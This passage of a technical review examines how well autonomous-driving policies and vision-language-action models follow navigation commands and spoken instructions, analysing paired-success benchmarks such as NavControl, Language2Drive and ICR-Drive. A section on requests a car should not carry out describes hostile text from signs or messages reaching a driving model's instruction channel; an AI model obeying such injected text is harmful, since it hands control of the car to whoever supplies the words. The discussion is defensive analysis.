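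Unlike paired success, CM gives partial credit to a policy that does the same thing whatever the command. On the test set, a policy that always carries out exactly one of the available commands would comply with 1,512 of 3,531 commands, or about 43%, so a compliance score should be compared with 43% rather than zero. The true baseline may be higher, because a car that stops before the intersection may count as being on every route.

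Wu and colleagues tested four policies, first with ordinary training data and then with the multi-command data added. Hydra-MDP and the team's NaviHydra score candidate paths and choose the best. NaviHydra also learns to predict NAVI for each candidate. SSR and TransFuser learn by imitation.

| Policy | Compliance (NAVI), before → after | PDM score, before → after | CM, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
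| SSR | 62.8% → 70.2% | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5% → 81.5% | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6% → 74.8% | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9% → 87.6% | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

Before the extra data, Hydra-MDP ignored 30.4% of commands, but its driving score did not reflect this. Its overall PDM score was 91.4, and its CM, which counts only the drives that complied, was 63.8. The other drives therefore contributed the remaining 27.6 points. Dividing that by their 30.4% share gives an average PDM score of about 91, nearly the same as for the drives that complied.

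The extra data improved compliance in all four policies, which is good evidence that the lack of alternative commands was part of the problem. Compliance also depends on what the policy learns to predict. The full version of NaviHydra complied with 87.6% of the commands in NavControl, but the version trained without NAVI as a target complied with only 64.8%. Removing the target had little effect on NAVSIM's ordinary test, where each scene comes with its original command. There, compliance for a version with lidar fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

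All four policies drove worse after the extra training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to intersections, where turns leave less room for error, and consider the loss a deliberate trade-off. But the test scenes were the same before and after, so their difficulty alone can't explain the fall. The policies may now attempt hard turns that they used to skip, or the new data may have made their driving worse in general. NaviHydra's average score on drives that complied (CM divided by NAVI) fell from about 91.5 to 88.5, which fits both explanations. Comparing scores on the original commands alone would help to tell them apart.

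The new data may well contain worse examples to imitate. No human drove the alternative routes, so for SSR and TransFuser the team used the candidate path with the best CM as the "expert". SSR's compliance rose by 7.4 points, but its driving got so much worse that its CM fell slightly.

Full compliance might not be desirable here. The map can permit a left turn that is a bad idea for a car two seconds from the intersection and in the wrong lane. A policy that safely continues straight, giving the passenger a detour, gets a CM of zero for the command, the same as a policy that obeys and crashes. With the extra data, NaviHydra's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.4 to 97.2 and TransFuser's from 96.7 to 88.8, even though TransFuser's CM went up.

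## Tests that change only the instruction

NavControl compares what a policy does under different navigation commands at the same intersection. Researchers can test ordinary-language requests the same way, but they have to make sure only the words change.

Both runs must use the same images, ego history and navigation command. Many newer planners generate paths partly at random, so researchers must also either match the random draws or repeat each run to measure how much the path varies under one instruction. A route point that changes along with the instruction spoils the comparison, because the car may be following the point rather than the instruction. Each instruction also needs a success criterion that a car following the other instruction would fail.

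Simpler tests remove the instruction or replace it with one from another scene. They need no new recordings or labels, but only switching between two feasible instructions in the same scene can show whether the policy follows them.

### Removing the instruction

In a removal test, the policy plans once with its instruction and once with an empty one, and researchers measure the average distance between the two paths. When Chen and colleagues tested three released models, the average distance was 2.511 meters for SimLingo, 0.178 meters for LMDrive and 0.064 meters for Qwen-Drive. Chen and colleagues added Qwen-Drive's instruction input themselves, so its small shift may reflect their addition as much as the model.

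A large shift in the path proves that the text affects it, but not that the policy interprets the text correctly. A network may react to an empty instruction simply because it is an unusual input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two policies for robot arms, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively weakly to one naming an object that wasn't in the scene. They also reacted strongly to a reversed direction, such as "right" instead of "left", so some of the wording clearly mattered.

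A small shift is also ambiguous, because another input may contain the same information. *NudgeVAD* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2026) builds on VAD, a planner that predicts three paths and uses a left, straight or right command to choose one. It adds a component that adjusts the path according to a written instruction. With reliable commands and a planner that had received extra training, removing the text raised the average error over six seconds by only 0.003 meters. With random commands in both training and testing, removing the text raised it by 0.36 meters, from 2.806 to 3.166. The design could use language, but language added almost nothing when the command already indicated the maneuver.

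Some studies check whether the system still completes the task, which is weaker evidence than a change in its path. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the images were usually enough to identify the task. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given a string of random letters as its instruction still picked up the salad dressing, as it had in training. The result also depends on which tasks are tested. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that blank instructions left a robot policy's performance largely unchanged on one group of tasks but lowered it significantly on long ones.

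### Shuffling instructions across scenes

A shuffle test gives each scene an instruction from another scene, while the images and the recorded path stay the same. Researchers then measure how much the training loss rises. Every instruction is still the kind of sentence the network trained on, so empty text can't be the cause of a rise.

When Chen and colleagues swapped in an instruction from another scene, SimLingo's loss rose by 0.232 for the shape of the path and by 1.289 for the points that set the car's speed. LMDrive's loss rose by only 0.011, so it predicted the recorded path almost as well with the wrong instruction as with the right one. The two models use different losses, so these numbers don't measure how much more one depends on language than the other.

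Shuffling instructions between scenes can understate how much a policy uses language, because many scenes get back the instruction they already had. If 80% of the instructions are "continue straight", 10% are "turn left" and 10% are "turn right", a random shuffle leaves 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the scenes with the same instruction.

The loss also measures only distance from the recorded path. If the driver turned left and the shuffled instruction is "turn right", a policy that turns right gets a higher loss, and so does one that veers off the road. The scene may also have no right turn to take.

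### Swapping requests within one scene

Chen and colleagues measured paired success for the swap test. Their results for all three tests are below, along with each model's average displacement error (ADE) under its original instructions.

| Model | ADE | Path shift after removal | Rise in loss after shuffling | Paired success after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0.842 m | 2.511 m | 0.232 (path), 1.289 (speed) | 50.00% |
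| Qwen-Drive | 1.413 m | 0.064 m | Not available | 21.13% |
| LMDrive | 0.203 m | 0.178 m | 0.011 | 3.20% |

It's more useful to compare the results within each row than to read the table as a ranking, because Qwen-Drive planned from real recordings and the other two worked in CARLA.

Qwen-Drive's path hardly moved when its instruction was removed, but it completed about a fifth of the pairs. In a related comparison, changing one request to another moved its path by 0.60 meters, nearly ten times as far as removing the instruction did. Removal may have had little effect because the original instruction describes what the driver did, which may be close to what the policy does by default. When the request changed, however, the path moved in the requested direction in only 22% of cases.

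*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included an earlier version of the swap test. The researchers took saved moments from CARLA and computed several possible futures for the car, such as a lane change, a new speed or a drive toward a traffic cone. The policy only had to predict the path for each instruction, so the researchers could ask for a crash without causing one. They scored each instruction separately, so a policy could do fairly well without following both instructions in any pair. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer apply the swap to recordings from real intersections, where they ask for every legal maneuver.

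Even when only the instruction changes, a driving score may not show whether the car obeyed it. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) replayed CARLA routes in *ICR-Drive* with the same traffic settings and random seeds but different instructions. On short routes, LMDrive's driving score fell from 70.40 to 36.76 when the new instruction contradicted the route, for example by telling the car to ignore the navigation and turn right. But the score rewards progress along the original route, so a car would lose points whether it obeyed the new instruction or got confused and stopped.

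The results for harmless changes are also hard to interpret. Rewording the instructions lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points on the short routes but raised it by 5 on the full set. Adding typing errors and odd capitals raised the full-set score by 9. Typing errors are unlikely to help a policy drive, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

### How Language2Drive works

Language2Drive is designed to run swap tests while the policy drives. The two runs in a pair start with the same map, vehicle positions, history and random seed, and only the instruction differs. The evaluator keeps the destination and reference path private, so the policy can't get the answer from them.

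The CARLA part has 64 pairs, divided equally among four kinds of task:

- single maneuvers, such as turning left or going straight
- behavior over a stretch of road, such as passing a slow truck or staying behind it
- named places, such as parking space B204 or its neighbor B205
- requests with several steps, such as visiting B208 and then F206, or the reverse

Each request has three wordings, for a total of 384 runs per system. Another 30 pairs use 23 scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads, with one wording per request, for a total of 60 runs per system.

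A program scores each run from the car's actual motion. For a turn, it checks which exit the car entered. For parking, the car must usually be inside the named space to within 0.2 meters, point within 15 degrees of the right direction, and stay below 0.2 meters per second for three seconds. If asked to hold a certain speed along a stretch of road, the car must cover the whole stretch at that speed, and stopping before reaching the stretch counts as failure.

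Let *j* be the request the car received and *k* the alternative. The verdict on the run is

s_j = O_j × (1 − O_k) × S × P × T × H,

where every factor is 1 or 0. O_j is 1 if the car did what request *j* asks, and O_k is 1 if it did what the alternative asks. The other factors stand for safety, progress, timing and stability. Because of the factor (1 − O_k), no single drive can satisfy both requests.

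A failed pair is informative only if both requests were possible, so You et al. had a driver program with access to private information carry out both in every pair, under three random seeds. This produced 180 successful runs in the reconstructed scenes. The account for CARLA describes live checks of only 47 selected cases, which did not cover every instruction in the larger collection that supplied the 64 pairs.

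A task that a program can do with private information may still be very hard for a policy with cameras. In one reconstructed scene, the car should drive at 20.25 to 21.75 km/h under one request and at 22.25 to 23.75 km/h under the other, over about a meter and a half of road. Few passengers would notice the difference. Speed tasks make up 21 of the 30 reconstructed pairs, although some have wider and more distinct ranges.

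### Individual and paired success

The benchmark has two main scores. The Strict Instruction Success Rate (SISR) gives credit for each request separately, while Counterfactual Paired Success (CFPS) requires both:

SISR = 100 × mean of (s₀ + s₁)/2

CFPS = 100 × mean of s₀ × s₁

Both means give every pair equal weight. When the car that always turns left is tested on pairs of left and straight requests, s₀ = 1 and s₁ = 0 for every pair. Each pair contributes (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 to the first mean and 1 × 0 = 0 to the second, so SISR is 50 and CFPS is 0. In general, SISR minus CFPS is half the percentage of pairs with exactly one success. Here that percentage is 100%, so the difference is 50.

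In CARLA, no system had an SISR above 12.24 or a CFPS above 1.04. The last column of the table, calculated from these results, gives the number of pairs to expect if a system's success at one request were independent of its success at the other.

| System | Successes in 384 runs | SISR | Completed pairs out of 192 | Pairs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 12.24 | 0 | 2.9 |
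| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 8.07 | 2 | 1.3 |
| SimLingo | 30 | 7.81 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 1.82 | 0 | 0.1 |
| OneVL | 2 | 0.52 | 0 | Under 0.1 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | Under 0.1 |
| All six | 118 | 5.12 | 4 | 5.4 |

In the completed pairs of tests, the driving changed with the instruction. Alpamayo 1.5 passed a slow vehicle when asked to pass and stayed behind it when asked to follow. SimLingo turned left or went straight as requested at two junctions.

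These abilities were fragile, since no system completed both halves of a pair under all three wordings. SimLingo succeeded with "Turn left at this intersection" but failed the safety check with two other phrasings of the same request. Because You and colleagues used only one random seed, they can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

### Testing the 93.2% figure

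The main result is that 93.2% of successes in CARLA (110 of 118) were one-sided, meaning that the system failed the other request in the pair. The remaining eight successes came from the four pairs in which the system completed both requests.

Low success rates alone would produce a figure nearly as high, so this one is not strong evidence that the systems ignore language. Suppose a system succeeds at any request with probability *p*, regardless of how it does on the other half of the pair. It completes both halves with probability p², so the one-sided share of its successes is 1 − p²/p, or 1 − p. If a system understood every request but completed only 10% of them, 90% of its successes would be one-sided.

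If each system succeeded on the two requests in a pair independently, at its own success rate, we would expect 5.4 completed pairs instead of the observed four, and about 91% of successes would be one-sided, close to the observed 93.2%. LMDrive's lack of a completed pair in 47 successes looks more suspicious but could still be chance, because those successes come from only 17 of the 128 requests, repeated in different wordings. Among 17 requests picked at random, there is about a 30% chance that no two belong to the same pair.

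Many of the failures may have had little to do with language. Alpamayo 1.5 was asked to park in B204 in one run and B205 in another. It drove more than 160 meters each time and parked in neither space, so these runs don't show whether it could tell the two requests apart.

The same caution applies to the reconstructed scenes, where Alpamayo 1.5 drove with 100% safety but completed no pairs. It succeeded in seven of 60 runs, so if success in one run of a pair were independent of success in the other, we would expect only 0.4 completed pairs out of 30. Its nearly perfect progress score doesn't help either, because the score accepts any position within five meters of the reference path, and the next lane is usually closer than that. In one pair, it failed to change lanes when asked but still scored 100 for progress.

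Paired success is more informative when individual success is higher. You et al. also tested four systems on WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of unusual driving scenes, where the systems only had to predict a path. Each of the 241 pairs contrasted a slow speed with a normal one, or stopping with going. DriveMA-2B fulfilled 38.38% of the requests. If its successes on the two requests in a pair were independent, it would have fulfilled both in about 15% of pairs, but it did so in 1.24%. The other three systems fulfilled 34% to 35% of the requests and never fulfilled both in a pair, compared with about 12% expected under independence. This is much better evidence that the systems tend to do the same thing whichever request they receive.

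### How far the paths move apart

The distance between the two paths in a pair doesn't depend on whether the car finishes the task. On 441 pairs from WOD-E2E, including some about turns and lateral moves, You and colleagues compared the paths that each system predicted for the two requests. Depending on the system, these were on average 0.178 to 0.355 meters apart, less than a tenth of the 3.962 meters between the reference paths for the two requests.

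A policy can comply without matching the reference paths, and a request to slow down slightly might need only a small change, but few of the changes were in the right direction. For each system, at most six pairs had both predictions more than half a meter closer to their own reference path than to the other one. These distances are the benchmark's strongest evidence that the tested systems barely respond to instructions, but they don't show why. The systems received the same high-level driving context for both requests, and in some scenes that context may have favored one of them.

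In the reconstructed scenes, the paths that Alpamayo 1.5 drove under opposite requests were a median of 0.15 meters apart. In the speed tasks, its speeds differed by a median of 0.21 km/h, much less than even the narrowest pairs of speed ranges require. Strict scoring is therefore unlikely to have hidden an ability to follow the requests. SimLingo's paths were 2.61 meters apart and its speeds differed by 3.51 km/h. It was the only system to complete a pair of requests in these scenes, and it completed one, driving at 3 to 7 km/h under one request and at 8 to 12 km/h under the other.

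A large difference between paths doesn't prove that a model followed its instructions. Impromptu-VLA's paths were 3.07 meters apart, more than SimLingo's, but it carried out none of its 60 requests.

### The relaxed scores

You et al. also report paired success under relaxed criteria, which is much higher in CARLA, at 35.94% for SimLingo and 30.73% for Alpamayo 1.5. Depending on the task, a car may meet these criteria by coming near the right exit or by driving through an enlarged parking area without stopping.

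The relaxed verdict drops the factor (1 − O_k), so one drive can count as a success for both requests. For example, a car that drives past two neighboring parking spaces might satisfy both requests because the areas are enlarged. The relaxed scores are reasonable measures of partial progress, but a high score doesn't show that the instruction made any difference.

The open-loop scores for WOD-E2E have names similar to those of the relaxed scores, but they do require the path to fail the alternative request. The low paired success in the open-loop results is therefore valid.

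### Requests that conflict with safety

In two of Language2Drive's six safety cases, the instruction is to park in an occupied space. The instructions in the other four are to overtake immediately when this is unsafe, follow another car with a gap of less than a second, drive at 14 meters per second or more despite a speed restriction, and cut in dangerously.

The six main systems passed the safety check in only seven of their 36 runs, but they carried out the prohibited request in only three runs, two by Alpamayo 1.5 and one by Impromptu-VLA. Most of the unsafe runs were therefore unsafe for some reason other than obedience. SimLingo, for example, failed the safety check in all six of its runs but never carried out the request.

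There are too few cases for the differences between systems to mean much. The cases also include no harmless requests for comparison, so they can't show whether a system refuses too much. LMDrive's two successful refusals are hard to interpret because the program scores only the driving, and a policy that ignores a dangerous request can look the same as one that rejects it.

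## Instructions in ordinary language

A passenger can't use a command such as "left" or "straight" to ask the car to pull in behind a white van. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes images and text and produces actions, can accept this request. But the swap tests suggest that current VLAs carry out few of the requests they get. This has to do with how the request reaches the planner and what the network learns from its training data to do with it.

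### From a sentence to a path

Language models work on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. SimLingo, a VLA from Wayve and the University of Tübingen, turns all its inputs into one sequence of tokens. Renz and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with 512 tokens for the camera image, followed by the car's speed as text, the route as either two points or a phrase such as "turn left", and the passenger's instruction. A small language model processes the sequence and writes text, such as a comment on what the car should do next. In one more pass, it produces two sets of points. One traces the path at one-meter intervals, and the other gives the car's position every quarter of a second. Conventional controllers use the first set to steer and the second to control speed.

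Codevilla and colleagues' branched design would need a separate head for every possible sentence, so the instruction is instead another input, which the network can learn to ignore.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models leave the last step to a second network. In the design that *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, a language model receives camera images, ego history and optional text as one sequence and writes out its reasoning. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the plan by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration *a* and a curvature κ for each tenth of a second. A simple vehicle model turns them into a path. If θ is the car's heading, *v* its speed and Δt the time step, then

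θ′ = θ + κvΔt + ½κa(Δt)² and v′ = v + aΔt.

At a steady 5 meters per second, a curvature κ of 0.1 per meter (a circle with a radius of 10 meters) turns the car by about 3 degrees per step and completes a quarter turn in just over three seconds. Reversing the sign of κ gives the same turn in the opposite direction. A few words of text therefore have to flip that sign when "turn right" replaces "turn left", even if the images and ego history favor a left turn.

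Alpamayo 1.5 added support for navigation text such as "turn left in 200m", according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes its successor, which has 34 billion parameters. In NVIDIA's simulator setup, this newer model receives its route only as language, with no points to steer toward. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents the whole Alpamayo family as teachers for smaller networks that would run in the car.

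The simulator setup also has an option to strengthen the text, called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the network makes one prediction p₁ with the instruction and another, p₀, without it, and then uses

p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀), with w greater than 1.

This exaggerates any difference the instruction makes (p₁ − p₀), so it has no effect when that difference is zero. The option needs two GPUs with at least 70 GB of memory each, and NVIDIA leaves it off by default.

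### Action Dreaming

Renz and colleagues' swap test is part of Action Dreaming, which also trains SimLingo on simulated scenes that pair several instructions with different paths. Suppose one instruction keeps the car in its lane and another moves it 3.5 meters to the left. A network that ignores the text will predict the same end point for both, so it has to use the text to bring its average end-point error below 1.75 meters.

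To calculate the path for "slower", the researchers simulate braking. For a lane change, they shift the route into another lane, which may be a parking lane or even the sidewalk. For driving toward an object, they bend the route through it and calculate the speed at which the car would reach it. These futures are approximate because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react. Each instruction also has a label for whether the action would be safe and, if it can't be carried out, a sentence explaining why. Half of SimLingo's training examples come from this collection and half from ordinary expert driving.

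In the resulting open-loop test, SimLingo carried out about 73% of the instructions. A comparison model trained only on CARLA's own commands carried out 28% according to the paper's text, or 25% according to its table. The comparison model fulfilled only 3% of the requests to change lanes. It fulfilled 56% of the requests to go faster, but these are a weak test because cars often speed up anyway.

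SimLingo's training and test instructions came from the same generator, which may partly explain why it did much worse in closed-loop tests by You and colleagues. For example, it could not do a U-turn, which its training had never included. But it sometimes adapted an instruction sensibly to the road. When told to turn left while in the right lane of a wide road, far from any junction, it moved to the left lane and stayed there. Training with Action Dreaming did not harm its ordinary driving. SimLingo scored 84.4 on Bench2Drive without Action Dreaming and 85.1 with it, which is within the variation between training runs.

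### Spoken instructions and later labels

For real recordings, the text usually comes from people or programs with access to the finished drive. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer call this text retrospective and compare it with prospective instructions, which someone speaks before the maneuver.

Suppose that 60 of 100 drivers turn left at a junction and 40 go straight, and that an annotator labels each drive afterwards. Every drive with the label "turn left" contains a left turn, so

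P(left | L′ = left, S) = 1.

If the annotator had instead written "turn left" on all 100 recordings, the same 60 drivers would have turned left:

P(left | do(L′ = left), S) = 0.6.

The label predicts the turn perfectly because the annotator copied it from the turn.

A network can still learn to follow instructions from such labels. Robotics researchers deliberately relabel finished attempts with the goals they actually achieved, and Martinez-Sanchez and Greer accept that this can work. They are more concerned about what the labels contain. An annotator has seen how the maneuver ended and may mention something that came into view only later. The label also has no natural timestamp, because nobody gave the instruction during the drive. *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes earlier datasets of driving explanations for the first flaw, and allows its own annotators to cite only causes visible before the decision.

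People often give directions that depend on timing. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded a passenger directing a driver while Google Maps ran silently, and compared the two sets of instructions on 87 maneuvers that both covered. Google Maps named the road in 93% of cases and the passenger in 1%. The passenger never gave a distance but used words such as "here" or "now" for 44% of the maneuvers, and an instruction like "right here" can mean a different street if someone says it two seconds later.

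The researchers then recorded 60 drives with Google Maps, used 54 of them to fine-tune four VLAs, and tested the VLAs on 28 drives with the passenger. Fine-tuning reduced the average displacement error over three seconds by 23% to 59%. Alpamayo 1.5 improved most. Its error fell from 1.887 to 0.775 meters, and its accuracy on right turns rose from 6% to 83%.

Hardly any of that improvement depended on the passenger's words. Removing the instruction changed the fine-tuned Alpamayo 1.5's error by only 0.003 meters. The instruction helped the fine-tuned Qwen-Drive most, reducing its error by 0.052 meters. These averages include long stretches with no turn in the next three seconds, where even a policy that followed instructions would have changed its path little. Before fine-tuning, Alpamayo 1.5 had predicted the path less accurately than a simple extrapolation of the car's speed and rate of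 turn, so much of its improvement may come from adapting to an unfamiliar camera setup.

### Alternative turns at real intersections

To test directly how models respond to instructions, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded 321 encounters with 117 intersections. They chose each turn at random from the legal ones, and a synthetic voice announced it once the car had cleared the previous intersection. They then froze the camera images and ego history at 15, 5 and 0 meters from the stop line and asked each model for every legal maneuver. An alternative request is one for a maneuver the driver didn't make, and accuracy is the share of these requests for which the model planned the requested maneuver. The numbers in parentheses are the gains, in percentage points, over the model's predictions with no instruction.

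| Model | 15 m | 5 m | Stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and command | 78% (+54) | 89% (+77) | 93% (+86) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence alone | 43% (+19) | 34% (+21) | Not available |
| Qwen-Drive, fine-tuned | 42% (+17) | 35% (+22) | 45% (+42) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% (+8) | 10% (+2) | 2% (0) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55% (+31) | 25% (+18) | 4% (+3) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31% (+2) | 27% (+2) | 23% (+1) |
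| Alpamayo 1.5, fine-tuned | 24% (+4) | 13% (+3) | 1% (0) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29% (0) | 27% (0) | 29% (0) |
| Impromptu VLA, fine-tuned | 29% (0) | 14% (−1) | 7% (+4) |

The gains are more informative than the accuracies. The released Impromptu VLA was not trained to take instructions and almost never predicts a turn, but it still scored 29% because about that share of the alternative requests were to go straight.

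Qwen-Drive responded to a discrete command far more reliably than to a sentence, and its design is a likely reason. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the navigation instruction enters the model twice, once as text for the language model and once as a signal that directly adjusts every layer of the planner. Because the planner received the direct signal during training, it could learn to follow instructions with little use of the text. The language model was also frozen while the planner trained, so it could not learn to process the sentence in a way that was more useful to the planner. Nobody has tested this explanation, but much of the 89% clearly comes from the command, the same kind of input that Codevilla and colleagues used in 2017.

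Fine-tuning taught Alpamayo 2 Super to respond to instructions, with gains of 31 and 18 points, up from 8 and 2. But the response faded as the car approached the intersection. At the stop line, the fine-tuned model's plan without an instruction matched an alternative maneuver only about 1% of the time, presumably because it almost always predicted the driver's own turn. The instruction raised the match rate to only 4%.

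By then the car's recent motion and the changing camera view probably reveal the turn. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested this by repeating the current image and setting the recorded motion to zero, as if the car had been parked at the line. Alpamayo 2 Super's accuracy rose to 34% and its gain to 15 points, while Qwen-Drive's accuracy with its command fell from 93% to 21%. The test can't isolate the effect of recorded motion, because it changes the images as well and produces an input unlike anything in normal driving.

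Several features of the study may make the models look worse than they are. Every model used a single forward camera. Alpamayo 2 Super received six black images in place of its other cameras, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) notes that the company tested Alpamayo 1.5 only with its standard four-camera setup. Qwen-Drive's training code is not public, so the researchers had to reconstruct its training loss. They also switched the model from reasoning to direct planning, which makes its results before and after fine-tuning harder to compare. At the stop line, the score makes no allowance for a car that has already begun to turn.

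The test is also open-loop, and the data come from one city and one passenger. Four people have written retrospective labels for the same drives, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have not yet trained models on them. The comparison in the study's title therefore remains open, with no evidence so far from their work that training on spoken instructions makes a network follow instructions better than training on retrospective labels does.

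### Paraphrased, vague and contradictory wording

A policy that responds to one sentence may not respond to another with the same meaning. For ICR-Drive, Hamid and colleagues wrote eight versions of each route's instructions in each of four styles. They tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, a similar policy that combines several cameras with lidar. The table gives driving scores out of 100.

| Wording | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full set | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full set |
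|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 35.63 | 70.20 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrased | 55.46 | 40.75 | 61.22 | 43.31 |
| Vague | 55.22 | 28.54 | 60.44 | 31.25 |
| Typing errors | 56.03 | 45.07 | 69.67 | 42.78 |
| Contradictory | 36.76 | 31.24 | 37.70 | 34.65 |

Hamid and colleagues repeated the test with instructions rewritten by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and some results changed a lot. Typing errors now lowered LMDrive's score on the full set by 5 points instead of raising it. Contradictory wording lowered BEVDriver's score on the short routes by 13 points, compared with 33 in the first test. Paraphrasing raised LMDrive's score on the full set both times, possibly because the baseline run with the original wording, used in both comparisons, went unusually badly.

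Vague and contradictory instructions had a more consistent effect, lowering the score for both policies on both sets of routes, whoever wrote the text. The drop is partly unavoidable when the wording is vague. For example, one instruction changes from "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" to "Make a turn up ahead", which omits the direction. The policies can't ask which way to turn, as a human driver would, and a wrong guess takes them off the route.

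The infraction score can hide this kind of failure. With vague wording on the full set, BEVDriver's infraction score rose from 0.82 to 0.95 (1 means no penalties), largely because it completed only 32% of the route, down from 60%.

### Requests a car should not carry out

One of the contradictory instructions in ICR-Drive tells the car to ignore the navigation and turn right. If the passenger wants this and the turn is safe, the car should turn right. If the instruction comes from someone with no authority over the car, it should keep to its route. A policy that obeys every instruction turns right in both cases, which gives control to whoever supplies the text rather than to the passenger.

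An instruction's wording can't prove who sent it, because anyone can claim authority in a sentence. Engineers therefore have to establish the source before the text reaches the network, and keep text from other sources, such as words on a sign or in a message, out of the instruction channel. This protects against hostile text only to the extent that the network treats the channel separately from its other input. A network that processes all its input as one sequence may still react to words that were never meant as instructions.

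An authorized person can also make an unsafe or impossible request. Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019), in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, deal with this by separating the command someone issues from the command the car executes. Their network first chooses the executed command from the issued one and the scene, and then drives accordingly:

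p(c_exe | c_iss, z, x), followed by p(a | c_exe, z, x),

where *x* is the camera image and speed, *z* is a hidden variable for whatever else affects the driving, and *a* is the action.

The training needed no new recordings. For a drive along a plain road, originally labeled "stay in lane", Wang and colleagues added copies in which the issued command was left, right or straight but the executed command was still "stay in lane". For a left turn at an intersection, they added a copy in which the issued command was "stay in lane" but the executed command was still "left". The network could then learn to ignore a turn command where there is no road to turn into, and to choose a turn when a command is missing.

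They then changed 10% of the commands at random during test drives in CARLA. Their network reached its destination in 83% of runs in the training town and 65% in the other town. None of the four networks without the extra examples exceeded 19% in either town. At a T-junction with no turn command, those networks drove straight into the barrier, while the new one turned right.

The simulated towns had no other traffic, so a command was unsafe only if it didn't fit the road. A command to turn across the path of an oncoming car is harder to handle, because the road allows the turn but the car should usually wait before making it. The method also can't correct a mistaken but feasible command. If a passenger says "left" but means "right" at an ordinary crossroads, the car can't detect the error from the scene.

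A separate executed command also helps engineers tell a rejected request from an ignored one, because they can compare the command the network selected with the one it received. They can also set the executed command themselves, which forces the car to turn, even onto a sidewalk, so access to that variable needs to be restricted.

SimLingo instead uses a flag in its text input. With the flag on, it should carry out any instruction, including one to speed up at a red light. With the flag off, it should reject unsafe instructions, and half of the Action Dreaming examples train it to do so. Renz and colleagues report how often SimLingo follows instructions with the flag on, but not how often it correctly rejects them with the flag off. A useful figure would also have to cover harmless instructions, because Cartender's gate against infeasible instructions also made its policy carry out fewer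 feasible ones.

In the one example shown of an impossible request, SimLingo was told to turn right at an intersection with no road to the right. Its planned path became slightly muddled, but the car went straight and stayed on the road. Going straight was reasonable, but a passenger would also need to be told that the turn wasn't possible.

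## Labelled maneuvers as a handle on behavior

A maneuver label describes what the car is doing or is about to do, such as changing lanes, yielding or stopping. A command only indicates where the route goes. Suppose the command is "straight" and a parked van blocks the lane. The car can wait behind the van, or it can move left, pass it and move back. Both options fit the command, but a label such as "change lane left" specifies the second.

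A passenger or navigation program supplies the command, but the policy usually chooses the maneuver itself. Labels give people control only if someone can override the policy's choice and the driving changes to match. In the van example, the test is to keep the scene fixed, change the label from "stop" to "change lane left", and check whether the path now goes around the van.

### Choosing the maneuver before the path

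*DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) has a vision-language model choose maneuvers before planning a path. The model describes the scene, then picks a sequence of short-term maneuvers, or "meta-actions", from 17 categories. It describes each decision by its action, the object it concerns and its duration, and finally writes out the points of the path. For the van, the description might be "change lane left, because of the van, until past it". The model is too slow to steer a car by itself, so a faster planner refines its path.

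In *Senna*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose the maneuver and a separate end-to-end policy to plan the path. In its successor, *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives one front-camera image, the navigation command and the car's speed. It picks one of four speed labels (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed or stop) and one of five direction labels (go straight, turn left or right, or change lanes left or right). An adapter turns these choices into a list of numbers that adjusts the planner.

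Song and colleagues also set the label from outside. In a simulated scene with an empty road, they fixed the speed label at "accelerate", "keep" or "decelerate" for a whole drive, and the resulting speeds clearly differed. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only speed in one scene. It doesn't show whether "change lane left" would take the car around a van.

Overriding the label may also be less effective than it looks, because the adapter passes on the language model's internal state too, and that state may still contain the original choice. Song and colleagues measured how well the planned path matched the chosen maneuver with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false matches. After the first stage of training, a version that passed on only the internal state scored 0.688, and one that also passed on the labels scored 0.701. The planner can therefore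 get most of the decision without the label.

A system can label maneuvers without giving the passenger any influence. In *OccVLA* (2025), a model predicts a maneuver in words and a small network turns it into a path, but the model receives no navigation command.

### Labels as an extra training task

Engineers can also train a network to predict the maneuver label as an auxiliary task, meaning an extra output whose error counts toward the training loss. A network trained to distinguish a lane change from a stop is more likely to represent the free space beside the van. But if the path doesn't depend on the predicted label, changing the label has no effect on the driving.

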